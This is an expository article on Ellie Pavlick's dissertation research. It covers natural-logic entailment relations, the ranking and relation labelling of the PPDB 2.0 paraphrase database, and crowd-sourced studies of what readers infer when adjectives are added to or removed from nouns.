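# Ellie Pavlick's doctoral research on paraphrase and adjective-noun inference

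## Textual entailment, natural logic and the aim of the dissertation

Ellie Pavlick is a computer scientist who runs the Language Understanding and Representation (LUNAR) Lab at Brown University. She received her doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2017 for research in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. She studied how the meanings of single words and short phrases determine which conclusions a reader can draw from a sentence.

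Most programs of the time compared expressions by similarity, which they learned from large amounts of text, for instance by recording which words tend to appear near each other. Pavlick (2017), in *Compositional Lexical Semantics in Natural Language Inference*, objected that similarity leaves out how two expressions are related. "Phone" and "telephone" mean the same thing, a tower is only one kind of building, and "open" and "close" are opposites. The Paraphrase Database (PPDB), a collection of English phrase pairs extracted automatically from translated texts, listed all these pairs without distinguishing between them.

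Hand-made resources did record the relation. Experts had entered synonyms, opposites, and broader and narrower terms in WordNet, the best known of these resources, but such work is slow and expensive. Pavlick labelled the two kinds of resource "Precise but Small" and "Big but Noisy" in her thesis defence slides, *Compositional Lexical Semantics for Natural Language Inference*.

### What counts as entailment

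To test whether programs get such relations right, researchers use a task called recognizing textual entailment, or natural language inference. The program receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. It usually chooses among three labels: entailment, contradiction and unknown.

"Follows" is used loosely here. Ido Dagan and colleagues, who defined the task in the mid-2000s, asked only whether a typical person who reads the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is "most likely true". The US standards agency NIST ran a later competition in the task, and its *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) calls this the standard definition.

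Logicians use a much stricter definition, in which p entails h only if h is true in every possible situation in which p is true. "Eddy is a cat" entails "Eddy is an animal" in this sense. Pavlick takes a pair that does not meet this definition from SICK, a set of test sentences drawn mostly from descriptions of images. The premise has two dogs running along a beach, the hypothesis has two dogs playing on the beach, and the expected answer is entailment. Most readers would accept the inference, but the dogs could be running because something is chasing them.

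Conversely, some logical entailments are not textual entailments. Korman, Mack and colleagues point out in *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018) that a self-contradictory sentence logically entails every sentence, and that a few axioms entail theorems nobody has yet proved, but no ordinary reader makes those inferences. They also found a problem with Dagan's wording. Someone who reads "Lions are dangerous" would correctly infer that they are reading something, and the definition, applied literally, counts that as an entailment. They propose asking instead what a reader would be *justified* in inferring from the proposition that the text expresses.

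Pavlick kept the older wording, and admitted that relying on people's intuitions left her categories less well defined than would be ideal. That seems acceptable for her purposes. The pairs she studied were mostly words, short phrases, or sentences that differ by one adjective, where oddities like the lion case rarely arise. If entailment is defined by what readers actually infer, a researcher can also measure it by asking them.

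Her opening example has a premise about riots in Denmark, sparked by twelve editorial cartoons offensive to Muhammad. The hypothesis is that twelve illustrations insulting the prophet caused unrest in Jordan. The two nearly match, since "Muhammad" and "the prophet" refer to the same man, a riot is a kind of unrest, and an editorial cartoon is a kind of illustration. But Denmark and Jordan are different places, so the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. A similarity score is unlikely to catch this mismatch, because country names appear in much the same contexts and so tend to score as similar.

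### The relations of natural logic

Pavlick turned to natural logic for a set of relations. This formalism states relations such as equivalence, entailment and exclusion directly between ordinary-language expressions, without translating them into logical formulas. Her version comes from *Natural Language Inference* (MacCartney, 2009), a Stanford dissertation that added exclusion to an older theory of containment between meanings.

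The theory treats each expression as standing for a set, its denotation. "Couch" denotes the set of all couches, a name such as "Denmark" denotes a set with one member, and a sentence denotes the set of possible situations in which it is true. Two such sets, X and Y, divide the universe U of everything under discussion into four regions (in both, in X only, in Y only, in neither). Each region is either empty or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 arrangements. MacCartney set aside the nine in which X or Y is empty or fills the whole universe, since such an expression makes no useful distinction. Seven remain, and Pavlick worked with five.

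| Relation of x to y | Sets | What follows | Example (x / y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | X = Y | y from x, and x from y | couch / sofa |
| Forward entailment | X ⊂ Y | y from x only | couch / furniture |
| Reverse entailment | Y ⊂ X | x from y only | furniture / couch |
| Exclusion (MacCartney's "alternation") | X ∩ Y = ∅ | not-y from x, and not-x from y | couch / table |
| Independence | X and Y overlap, and neither contains the other | nothing either way | couch / antique |

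A universe of n things has 4ⁿ ordered pairs of sets, and by MacCartney's count 4ⁿ − 4·3ⁿ + 6·2ⁿ − 4 of them are independent. With twenty things, that is almost 99 per cent of the pairs. Independence is therefore the default, and a program needs positive evidence before it assigns any other relation.

The two relations missing from the table, negation and cover, both require that X and Y together include everything in the universe. The sets do not overlap under negation ("living" and "non-living"), but they do under cover. For example, everything is either an animal or non-human, and a dog is both. Pavlick merged negation into exclusion because ordinary word pairs rarely account for every possibility. A meal that is not good need not be bad, and people do not always take "she isn't intelligent" to mean "she is unintelligent".

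This loses information, which she illustrates with "The claim is not true" and "The claim is false". If "true" and "false" exhaust the possibilities, the second sentence follows from the first, but a program cannot infer this if it is given only that the two words exclude each other. (The dissertation labels the entailment between the sentences a contradiction, which looks like a slip.) She dropped the cover relation altogether. It hardly ever arises when someone replaces a word or inserts an adjective, and its clearer uses involve verbs such as "hesitate to".

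### From premise to hypothesis, one edit at a time

MacCartney's method turns the premise into the hypothesis through a series of small edits that each insert, delete or replace one expression. For every edit, the program finds the relation between the old expression and the new one, works out how the rest of the sentence affects that relation, and combines the result with that of the earlier edits. Words like "no" elsewhere in the sentence can reverse an entailment. "Brown dog" entails "dog", but "no brown dogs barked" does not entail "no dogs barked"; instead, "no dogs barked" entails "no brown dogs barked".

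His worked example starts from "Stimpy is a cat" and ends at "Stimpy is not a poodle".

1. Replace "cat" with "dog". The relation is exclusion.
2. Insert "not". This edit generates negation, and exclusion followed by negation comes to forward entailment: if Stimpy is a cat, Stimpy is not a dog.
3. Replace "dog" with "poodle". Taken alone this is reverse entailment, since poodles are only some of the dogs, but under "not" it flips to forward entailment. Two forward entailments in a row make another, so the hypothesis follows.

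The second step uses the negation relation. Pavlick did not need it because she looked at single replacements and insertions, and filtered out sentences with an obvious "no" or "not" when she sampled contexts for adjectives.

The same procedure explains the cartoons example more exactly. The matching parts are related by equivalence or forward entailment, and these combine to give forward entailment. Then "Jordan" replaces "Denmark". The two names exclude each other, but the sentences around them do not, since riots in Denmark are compatible with unrest in Jordan. MacCartney notes a similar effect with verbs, where "cats" excludes "dogs" but "eats cats" is independent of "eats dogs". Forward entailment followed by independence leaves the relation undetermined, so the right label for the pair is "unknown", and "contradiction" would be too strong. A contradiction requires the two sentences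 to describe a single event in ways that cannot both be true. Pavlick's slides include such a case, in which the premise says that Hillary Clinton made a remark at a press conference and the hypothesis says that she made it privately.

Long chains of inference lose information. Two exclusions in a row leave almost every relation possible between the first and last terms. Gasoline excludes water and water excludes petrol, yet gasoline is petrol. A rose excludes an orchid and an orchid excludes a daisy, but a rose also excludes a daisy. When MacCartney joined randomly chosen relations on a computer, it took five joins on average before no information remained. The human-reader standard adds to the problem, because a series of steps that are each "most likely" true can lead to an unlikely conclusion. Korman and colleagues conclude that textual entailment is not transitive.

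A bigger gap here is that the method must be given the relation for each edit. MacCartney's program predicted it with a trained classifier, but in his theory he left the matter to the study of word meaning and offered rules of thumb. His rules were to look up replacements in a resource like WordNet, and to assume forward entailment for deletions and reverse entailment for insertions. He noticed that "fake", "former" and "alleged" break the rule for deletions and insertions, and wrote that he had no complete typology of such cases. Most of Pavlick's dissertation can fairly be read as work on finding these relations, both when one expression replaces another and when a modifier is inserted or deleted.

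### Three classes of adjective

Pavlick takes a linguistic typology of adjectives from a 1995 paper by Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee. It classifies adjectives by how they affect the noun's denotation. "Red" is *subsective*, because the red cars are a subset of the cars. "Fake" is traditionally *privative*, because on this view no fake gun is a gun. "Alleged" is *plain non-subsective*, because an alleged thief may or may not be a thief.

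Some subsective adjectives, such as "red", pick out a fixed set of things, so the red cars are the overlap of the red things and the cars. "Good" does not work this way, because a good student is not necessarily a good person, so there is no fixed set of good things to overlap with the students.

In *So-Called Non-Subsective Adjectives* (2016), Pavlick and Callison-Burch used the adjective classes to predict whether a sentence entails the new sentence made by inserting or deleting an adjective.

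| Class | Example | Phrase (AN) and noun (N) | Predicted for insertion | Predicted for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsective | red car | AN ⊂ N | unknown | entailment |
| Plain non-subsective | alleged thief | AN partly inside N | unknown | unknown |
| Privative | fake gun | AN ∩ N = ∅ | contradiction | contradiction |

Builders of language software had been relying on this table, though people's judgements turned out to depart from it considerably. Some entailment programs penalised every insertion or deletion of a non-subsective adjective, and some programs that extract facts from text drew no rules from sentences containing one. This caution was reasonable in cases such as a test premise cited by Pavlick and Callison-Burch, in which a judge accepts the guilty pleas of "would-be hijacker" Zacarias Moussaoui. The hypothesis is that Moussaoui participated in the September 11 attacks.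 To recognise that this does not follow, a program has to account for how "would-be" changes the meaning of "hijacker".

Linguists disagree about the privative class. "Is that gun real or fake?" sounds like a normal question, but it should sound strange if guns by definition exclude fake guns. Partee later argued that the noun's denotation expands to include fake guns, which would make "fake" another subsective adjective. Guillermo Del Pinal proposed instead that a noun's meaning has two parts, and that "fake" changes one (what a gun is for, say) but not the other. The debate is still open. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) again presents privative adjectives as a difficulty for theories of composition, the process of building a phrase's meaning from its words' meanings, and lists several competing accounts.

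### The plan of the dissertation

The dissertation first treats words and short phrases as indivisible units and assigns each pair in PPDB one of the natural logic relations. This approach quickly becomes impractical for longer phrases, because a vocabulary of N words allows Nᵏ sequences of k words. With 10,000 words, there are a trillion possible three-word sequences, most of which will never occur in any text. Yet people understand "purple cat" without having seen one. The next part therefore studies what readers infer from modifier-noun phrases and whether existing programs draw the same inferences.

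The last part, from work with Marius Pasca, deals with the meaning of modifiers. Natural logic can represent that enthusiastic crowds are a subset of crowds, but not what makes a crowd enthusiastic. Pavlick represented a modifier as a list of properties in plain English. Her program found these properties by looking for paraphrases that state how the modifier relates to the noun, such as "composers active in the 1950s" for "1950s composers". The test was to find the members of narrow classes like "1950s American jazz composers". Few texts apply that whole label to Charles Mingus, but separate sentences describe him as a composer, connect him with jazz and with America, and place him in the 1950s. A program that interprets each modifier separately can combine these sentences, and it found class members better than methods that treated the label as one unit.

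Chris Callison-Burch supervised the dissertation, and Dagan and the linguist Florian Schwarz sat on the committee. The dissertation's stated aim was to "incorporate linguistic theories of semantics into data-driven models". Pavlick did not want to give up learning from large amounts of text, which had brought real advances in translation and speech recognition. But she argued that a program that learns only from which words occur together has trouble with rare phrases, accidental correlations and unwritten context. The work on word pairs combined the two approaches. It took its relations from natural logic and used a classifier trained on human labels to choose among them for each entry in PPDB.

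## PPDB 2.0: how paraphrases were ranked and labelled

Before Pavlick worked on PPDB, Ganitkevitch, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (*PPDB*, 2013) released a first version extracted from more than 106 million pairs of translated sentences. The texts included European Parliament debates, United Nations documents and film subtitles, and paired English with 22 other languages. Two 2015 papers, both with Pavlick as first author, turned this collection into PPDB 2.0. One re-ranked the paraphrases of each phrase from best to worst, and the other labelled each pair with the relation between its two members.

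### Pivoting

The pairs come from a method called pivoting, which Colin Bannard and Callison-Burch proposed in 2005. If two English phrases translate the same foreign phrase, they probably mean the same thing. For example, the German "festgenommen" is translated as "thrown into jail" in one sentence in the collection and as "imprisoned" in another, so the two English phrases become a pair.

1. A program matches the words and phrases of each foreign sentence with those of its English translation.
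2. From the number of matches it estimates p(f|e), the chance that the English phrase e corresponds to the foreign phrase f, and p(e|f), the chance in the opposite direction.
3. To score e2 as a paraphrase of e1, it goes from e1 to each foreign phrase f and back to e2. It multiplies the two probabilities along each route and adds up the routes.

p(e2|e1) ≈ Σ_f p(e2|f) p(f|e1)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "thrown into jail" is translated as "festgenommen" 70 per cent of the time and as "inhaftiert" 20 per cent of the time. In the other direction, "festgenommen" is translated as "imprisoned" 10 per cent of the time, and "inhaftiert" is translated as "imprisoned" 50 per cent of the time. If no other German phrase links the two, "imprisoned" scores 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.17 as a paraphrase of "thrown into jail".

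The formula is only approximate because p(e2|f) does not depend on the original English phrase. This can produce bad paraphrases when f has several meanings. For "berries", version 1.0 ranked "embayments" first and "racks" third, ahead of "raspberries" and "blueberries", probably because the French word "baies" can mean berries, bays or equipment racks. Other bad pairs come from errors in matching phrases between languages. Translators also sometimes choose a broader or narrower term than the original, which produces pairs that are related but not equivalent.

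Ganitkevitch and colleagues had attached 33 scores to each pair, but the standard ranking used only seven, with weights set by hand. Four were versions of the pivoting probability, two concerned the phrases' grammatical category, and one penalised rarely observed pairs. None of the seven compared the English contexts in which the two phrases appear, the obvious place to look for evidence against "embayments".

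### Learning a better ranking

In *PPDB 2.0* (2015), Pavlick, Rastogi and colleagues replaced the hand-set weights with weights learned from human ratings. They sampled 26,455 pairs, asked five people to rate each on a five-point scale, and averaged the ratings. They fitted a ridge regression, which predicts the rating from a weighted sum of features. It penalises large weights to reduce the influence of chance patterns in the data. The model used the 33 old scores and 176 new features, such as the words two phrases share, their relation in WordNet and the similarity of their contexts.

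To test the model, the researchers repeatedly held out 200 phrases together with all their paraphrases. The model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no connection. The version 1.0 ranking and the plain pivoting probability both reached 0.41, so the hand-set formula was no improvement by this measure. Word2vec, a widely used program that represents words as lists of numbers learned from their contexts, reached 0.46. The comparison somewhat favours the new model because it was the only one trained on such ratings. Word2vec was also at a disadvantage with phrases because the researchers represented each phrase by its rarest word.

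The rated pairs came evenly from across the range of pivoting probabilities, but someone who looks up a phrase cares mostly about the top of the list. Pavlick and colleagues therefore also collected ratings for every paraphrase of 100 phrases from Wikipedia. They counted a paraphrase as good if its average rating was at least 3, and 16 per cent of the judgements met that standard.

Mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.86 to 0.95. This is the average score across phrases, where a phrase scores 1 if the first good paraphrase comes first in its list, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. Average precision, which depends on how near the top *all* the good paraphrases are, rose from 0.64 to 0.72. With a stricter cutoff of 4.5 for a good paraphrase, the new ranking scored only 0.61 and 0.49 on the two measures. Users could thus expect an acceptable paraphrase at the top of most lists, but very close ones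 remained hard to pick out.

The new list for "berries" begins with "strawberries", "raspberries", "blueberries" and "blackberries", followed by "fruits" and "fruit". "Embayments" is no longer in the top ten. None of the first six words is a synonym of "berries". Four name kinds of berry and two are more general, but the ranking does not record this difference.

### Five labels from crowd workers

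Pavlick, Bos and colleagues supplied this information in *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing* (2015). They adapted the natural logic relations into five labels:

- equivalence ("distant" / "remote")
- entailment in one direction ("sneaker" / "footwear")
- exclusion ("nobody" / "someone")
- other relation ("swim" / "water")
- unrelated ("car" / "family")

Logically, the last two are both cases of independence. Pavlick separated them mainly so that workers would not label loosely related pairs such as "eye" and "face" as entailment.

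The researchers took about 9,600 pairs of words and short phrases that occur in both PPDB and SICK, with one member of each pair in a premise and the other in its hypothesis. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled each pair, and the researchers used the majority label. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

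The supplement to *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing* reports workers' agreement on each option, which was highest for exact opposites (0.75) and lowest for pairs that are mutually exclusive without being opposites (0.41). About a quarter of the votes ended in a tie, which the researchers broke at random, so some of the "true" labels are partly random. Pavlick reports lower agreement in her dissertation, with 0.36 for the SICK pairs and 0.20 for a random sample of PPDB, whose vocabulary is more abstract.

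Workers had particular trouble with exclusion between very different things. They labelled "dog" and "dirt" as unrelated, although nothing is both. Pavlick thought such errors did little practical harm, since a program rarely has to work out that "Fido is a dog" rules out "Fido is dirt".

### What English text and translations each reveal

A logistic regression classifier then learned to predict the labels by combining weighted features into a probability for each label. Its monolingual features came from a large collection of English news. Some measured how much two phrases share contexts, and others recorded the patterns that connect them. For instance, "separate X from Y" suggests exclusion, and "X known as Y" suggests equivalence more than entailment. The bilingual features were the pivoting scores and the proportion of translations that two phrases share.

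Opposites appear in similar contexts, as do words like "Denmark" and "Jordan", so comparing contexts can make them look alike. One standard measure ranked "large" / "small" and "different" / "same" among the most similar pairs. A one-directional measure instead calculates what share of one phrase's uses occur in contexts where the other also appears. It is good at finding entailment because most things people write about little boys they also write about boys, while the reverse is true less often. Ranking pairs by the share of translations they have in common put pairs like "dad" / "father" near the top. Opposites rank lower because a translator choosing among several words for "large" would hardly ever use the word for "small".

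The table gives the percentage of pairs with each human label that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Human label | Monolingual features only | Bilingual features only | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | 58 | 62 | 83 |
| Entailment | 51 | 5 | 76 |
| Exclusion | 37 | 30 | 73 |
| Other relation | 23 | 35 | 64 |
| Unrelated | 71 | 78 | 88 |

The classifier mistook 26 per cent of the exclusion pairs for equivalence when it used only monolingual features, and 6 per cent when it used only bilingual ones. With bilingual features alone, however, it missed nearly all the entailments, labelling more than 80 per cent of them as equivalence or "other relation". The last column also includes relations from WordNet and simple checks on wording, such as whether one phrase contains the other, so the improvement does not come only from combining English text with translations.

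The full classifier agreed with the human label on 79 per cent of pairs from the SICK test sentences. Always answering "unrelated" would have scored about 39 per cent. In about a quarter of its errors, the classifier confused "unrelated" with "other relation", which makes no difference to an inference.

### The Nutcracker experiment

To test whether the labels helped with whole sentences, Pavlick and colleagues gave them to Nutcracker, an entailment program built by Johan Bos and others. Nutcracker translates the premise and hypothesis into logical formulas. One component then searches for a proof that the hypothesis follows, and another searches for a contradiction. If both fail, the program labels the pair "neutral", equivalent to the standard label "unknown". "Neutral" is the correct label for 56 per cent of the test pairs.

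Nutcracker cannot connect "bride" with "girl" by logic alone, so it needs a list of word relations. It received a synonymy rule for each pair the classifier labelled as equivalence, an "is a" rule for each entailment and an "is not a" rule for each exclusion. Independent pairs produced no rule.

| Source of word relations | Accuracy (%) | Proofs found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 878 |
| WordNet | 77.5 | 1,051 |
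| PPDB, treating every pair as synonyms | 77.5 | 1,091 |
| New PPDB labels | 78.0 | 1,197 |
| WordNet and new labels | 78.4 | 1,230 |
| WordNet and human labels | 78.6 | 1,232 |

(The unlabelled pairs came from PPDB's "XL" size, which did best of the six sizes in this test.)

The paper credits the new labels with 17 per cent more proofs than WordNet, but that increase, from 1,051 proofs to 1,230, came when Nutcracker used both resources. With the new labels alone, it found 1,197 proofs, about 14 per cent more than with WordNet. The paper also credits the labels with 51 per cent recall on entailment (the share of true entailments that the program finds). According to the fuller results in the dissertation, recall was 49 per cent with the labels alone and 51 per cent with both resources.

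The gain in accuracy is even smaller. Half a percentage point on roughly 4,900 test pairs is about 25 more correct answers, from 146 additional proofs. Some of the new proofs were wrong. When Nutcracker answered "entailment", it was right 99 per cent of the time with WordNet and 92 per cent with the new labels. Treating every PPDB pair as a synonym had already matched WordNet's accuracy, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the pairs themselves.

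The strongest evidence for the classifier is in the last two rows, where its labels did almost as well as human ones. In one case, a mistake by the classifier helped. The premise was that someone is not playing piano, and the hypothesis was that a person is playing a keyboard. The expected answer was "neutral", but with the human labels Nutcracker found a contradiction. The classifier had wrongly marked "piano" and "keyboard" as unrelated, so with its labels Nutcracker found no proof and gave the right answer by default.

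SICK was also an easy setting for both resources because its vocabulary is small and concrete. Pavlick and colleagues expected PPDB to offer a greater advantage over WordNet in richer texts, where WordNet covers fewer of the words. But the classifier did worse on such texts. Its score for exclusion, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.74 on SICK to 0.34 on pairs from a set of news sentences.

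### From the test set to the whole database

The published sizes of PPDB vary widely because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 221.4 million | All entries in English version 1.0: 8.1 million single-word pairs, 73.2 million phrase pairs and 140.1 million grammatical patterns |
| 169.6 million | The same, without entries that pair an expression with itself |
| Over 150 million | "Paraphrase rules", including patterns, in the labelling paper |
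| Over 100 million | Paraphrases in version 2.0, according to its announcement |
| Over 77 million | Phrase pairs in the largest release |
| About 24 million | Word and phrase pairs with a predicted label, in the dissertation |
| Over 14 million | Rules for words and phrases of up to three words |
| 26,455 | Pairs that people rated for quality |
| About 14,000 | Pairs from entailment test sets that people labelled with a relation |

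The patterns are templates such as "the X of the Y" / "the Y's X". The 77 million figure is probably higher than the 24 million figure because the database lists a pair again for each grammatical category, while the lower figure includes only unique pairs. The database comes in six sizes. Equivalence is the most common relation in the smallest, which has about 700,000 pairs, while independence is the most common in the largest.

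The 79 per cent accuracy does not hold across the whole database. When workers checked samples of the classifier's labels there, they confirmed 82 per cent of the exclusions, 67 per cent of the equivalences, 34 per cent of the "unrelated" labels, 20 per cent of the "other relation" labels and 17 per cent of the entailments. The classifier had found only 430 exclusions in all. Weighted by how often the classifier used each label, the overall confirmation rate is about one in three.

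The low figure for entailment is not very damaging, because most of the errors were pairs that were actually equivalent, and a program that treats a couch as a kind of sofa will still infer "sofa" from "couch". Agreement among the workers on random PPDB pairs was also poor, so the check itself is uncertain. Even so, someone using the full database had good reason to trust the equivalence labels more than the entailment ones. For the grammatical patterns, the classifier treated the placeholders as words, and the researchers released those labels with a warning that people should use them at their own risk.

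Version 2.0 also includes scores for formality and complexity, which can help a program simplify a text. For example, "the finalization" is rated the most complex paraphrase of "the end", while "the last part" is rated simpler. The release also adds word embeddings, which are lists of numbers like word2vec's but learned from translations as well as English text.

### One label for every context

The database stores one label for each pair, whatever sentence the words appear in. In her dissertation, Pavlick states the assumptions behind this. One is that the two expressions refer to the same thing. "Mother" and "father" therefore exclude each other, as in "Sam is my mother" and "Sam is my father", even though a person can have dinner with both. Another is that each word has whichever sense relates it to the other. "Bank" means the side of a river when paired with "riverside", and a financial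 institution when paired with "credit union". If several senses fit, the most common one is used.

Pavlick conceded that these assumptions often fail outside simple texts, and that the Nutcracker result was probably due largely to SICK's plain vocabulary. "Man" and "bird" have other senses, but those senses rarely appear in captions. She suggested adding word senses to the database, accounting for context when a program uses the database, or doing both.

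*Adding Context to Semantic Data-Driven Paraphrasing* (2016), by Vered Shwartz and Ido Dagan, reports a test of whether the labels held in context. Shwartz and Dagan took 375 of the human-labelled pairs, leaving out those labelled unrelated. For each, they found ten pairs of news sentences, with one word in each sentence, and asked workers to label the words again as used there. The equivalence label still applied in 61 per cent of cases, but entailment and exclusion in only about 40 per cent. Most of the changed labels became "unrelated". "Piece" and "strip", for example, count as equivalent out of context, but are unrelated when one sentence is about gold pieces and the other about a strip club.

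This test probably overstates how often the labels mislead an entailment program. Shwartz and Dagan picked the two sentences at random from different articles, but a premise and its hypothesis usually share a topic, so their word senses are more likely to match.

Shwartz and Dagan also compared ways of predicting the new labels, using a score that combines precision and recall. The stored human labels scored 0.288 and the PPDB 2.0 classifier 0.556. The selection of pairs explains at least part of why the classifier outscored the kind of human labels it was trained on. No pair in the test had "unrelated" as its stored human label, so those labels were wrong wherever context removed the relation, while the classifier could still predict "unrelated". A new classifier that also compared each word with the other word's sentence reached 0.670. Context clearly helped, though they still called the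 performance mediocre.

Other researchers later used PPDB to align matching parts of sentences and to translate questions into database queries. Cocos, Wharton, Pavlick and colleagues used it to order adjectives by strength, which neither the quality ranking nor the five labels could do. The supplement to *Learning Scalar Adjective Intensity from Paraphrases* (2018) describes how they searched PPDB for pairs in which an adverb and an adjective together match a single adjective. If "really hot" is a paraphrase of "scalding", then "scalding" is probably stronger than "hot". They joined these pairs into a network and used it to order the adjectives.

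## What people infer from adjective-noun phrases

A database like PPDB cannot list every adjective with every noun, so programs relied on a general rule that an adjective narrows its noun. In her talk abstract *Compositional Entailment in Adjective-Nouns*, Pavlick raised two questions about this rule: when a speaker can add an adjective without giving new information, and when adding or removing one produces a contradiction. She and Callison-Burch had tested both questions on ordinary readers in two studies published in 2016.

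### Adding adjectives to other people's sentences

Pavlick and Callison-Burch begin *Most babies are little and most problems are huge* with two sentences about a laugh. Readers have no reason to infer from "Again his laugh echoed in the gorge" that the laugh was bitter, but they would probably accept "bitter laugh" after reading "Her laugh was rather derisive."

To find out how common such cases are, they took sentences from news, image captions, online debate forums and prose fiction. In each genre they chose the 100 nouns that occur with the largest number of different adjectives, and the ten most frequent adjectives for each noun. For each pair, they then found three sentences in which the noun had no adjective and inserted the adjective before it.

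They avoided sentences that already contained the adjective because, in a pilot test on 500 phrases from news, these produced many more judgements that the adjective followed. For example, a reader of "investor confidence in the U.S. financial system" would infer "financial" from "investor confidence" even if the word were removed. Leaving such sentences out gave a wider range of answers, but the study probably underestimates how often adjectives are redundant where writers actually use them.

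Three workers on Mechanical Turk rated each pair of sentences in both directions, on a five-point scale from definite contradiction to definite entailment. The scale allowed for inferences that are likely but not certain. For example, a cat looking out through a screen door is probably a domestic cat. An average rating below 2.5 counted as contradiction, one above 3.5 as entailment, and anything between as unknown.

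The insertion and deletion answers together identify the relation between the phrase and the noun.

| Insertion | Deletion | Relation of phrase to noun | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | Equivalence | entire universe / universe |
| Unknown | Entailment | Forward entailment | brown dog / dog |
| Entailment | Unknown | Reverse entailment | possible solution / solution |
| Contradiction | Contradiction | Exclusion | former senator / senator |
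| Unknown | Unknown | Independence | alleged criminal / criminal |

(The published table swaps forward and reverse entailment, which contradicts the diagram in the same paper.)

Pavlick and Callison-Burch kept 5,560 of 11,910 sentences after filtering. They removed nearly half of the material because workers marked it as making no sense, including "The answer is that they are both own right". They also dropped pairs on which no two of the three workers gave the same rating. A new group of workers then rated a tenth of the remaining pairs again, and the intraclass correlation between the two rounds was 0.77, where 1 would be perfect consistency. That is good agreement for such a subjective task, but the filter had already removed many of the sentences that people read differently.

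In captions, about 85 per cent of the insertions gave forward entailment, as the rule predicts. In forum posts, 36 per cent gave equivalence, meaning readers thought the adjective added nothing. Part of this difference must come from the adjectives. Frequent phrases in the captions include "green bench" and "striped vest", while the forums have "own experience" and "whole story". Readers can't guess a bench's colour without the adjective, but they can usually assume that an experience someone reports in an argument is their own.

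### What readers take for granted

Sometimes the rest of the sentence implies the adjective or rules it out. An attack that "killed at least 12 civilians" is a deadly attack. A 9–2 record cannot be perfect, so inserting "perfect" produced a contradiction. In other cases, readers accept the adjective even though nothing in the sentence implies it. Pavlick and Callison-Burch read examples of these cases and found two patterns.

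Readers assume the properties of a typical case, so they accept "sandy beach" for "beach" and "little baby" for "baby". The inference depends on the noun as much as the adjective, since saying that someone has control implies that they do not have little control.

Readers also assume that a thing is real, relevant and worth mentioning. They take an answer to be correct, and a problem to be current and even huge. Inserting "real" gave entailment in nearly every sentence, and inserting "false" gave contradiction just as often.

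Neither pattern would let a program determine the inference from the two words alone. In Pavlick's dissertation, workers judged 1,215 adjective-noun pairs in more than one sentence, and 32 per cent of the pairs changed relation from one sentence to another. Workers inferred that the crowd was enthusiastic from "The crowd roared", but not from "I look around at the crowd". For "ridiculous claim", they accepted the adjective when the writer called the claim a lie, left it open when the writer said that basic astronomy "takes care of this claim", and rejected it when the writer was talking about "my claim". Some of these changes are probably noise, because a small change in one of three ratings can push the average across a cutoff, but the examples make it unlikely that noise explains all of them.

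For about 4 per cent of the pairs, the workers' judgements formed a combination that is not in the table. In one pair, the premise was that President Bush is travelling to Michigan to make remarks on the economy. Workers judged that this contradicts the version with "Japanese economy", but that the "Japanese economy" version entails the original. These answers make no sense as statements about sets, because they would mean that every Japanese economy is an economy but no economy is a Japanese economy.

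The answers are quite reasonable as judgements of likelihood, which is what the task had asked for. Suppose, with an invented figure, that 2 in 100 such speeches in Michigan concern Japan's economy. Someone who hears only that a speech was about "the economy" should think it very unlikely that it was about Japan's, but someone who hears that it was about the Japanese economy knows that it was about an economy. If one statement rules out another, the second also rules out the first, but a statement can make another unlikely without the reverse being true.

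Default assumptions can also rule out deleting an adjective. Readers did not infer that Obama said the economy is improving from a sentence in which he cites evidence that the local economy is improving. When a president says "the economy", they take it to mean the national one.

### "Alleged", "mock" and other difficult adjectives

The other study was about adjectives that are supposed to break the rule. In 2014, Nayak, Kowarsky and colleagues had compiled 60 of them in *A Dictionary of Nonsubsective Adjectives*, using earlier papers, lists of synonyms and the output of a classifier. Pavlick and Callison-Burch sorted these into 24 privative and 36 plain non-subsective adjectives, based on their own reading of the literature.

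This time they used newspaper sentences that already contained one of the adjectives, to see how writers use them. They chose up to ten sentences for each adjective, each with a different noun. Five workers rated every sentence against a copy without the adjective, again in both directions. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.44. The dissertation's analysis covers 459 sentences and 54 adjectives. Pavlick dropped "deputy", for instance, because workers did not seem to know that a deputy chairman is not the chairman.

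Deleting the adjective preserved entailment in 96 per cent of 100 ordinary control phrases. For plain non-subsective adjectives, where the expected answer was "unknown", the figure was still 80 per cent.

The rest of the sentence explains many of these answers. One sentence is about an investigation into a man's "alleged role". He may have had no role, but it is still an investigation into his role. A jobs programme designed for "an expected surge in unemployment" is designed for a surge, even if the surge never comes.

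What people infer also depends on the noun. Pavlick noticed that these adjectives often modify abstract nouns that already express uncertainty, such as "claim", "possibility" and "alternative". A potential danger is still a danger, but she doubted people would call a potential president a president. She left concrete nouns like "president" for later work.

The list also inflates the figure. Nayak and colleagues had marked "erroneous", "faulty", "mistaken", "spurious" and "unsuccessful" as subsective in the strict sense, because an erroneous attribution is still an attribution. Four of the five were in the plain non-subsective group. Some other phrases in the sample, like "dubious claim" and "suspicious behavior", also look subsective. The traditional theory would predict entailment for all of these, so the 80 per cent figure is better evidence against treating every adjective on the list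 alike than against the theory.

Privative adjectives gave more surprising results. The dissertation found exclusion in only 16 per cent of the sentences. The most common result, at 37 per cent, was the same asymmetric pattern as in the "Japanese economy" example. Readers rejected "fake ID" after seeing "ID" but accepted "ID" after seeing "fake ID".

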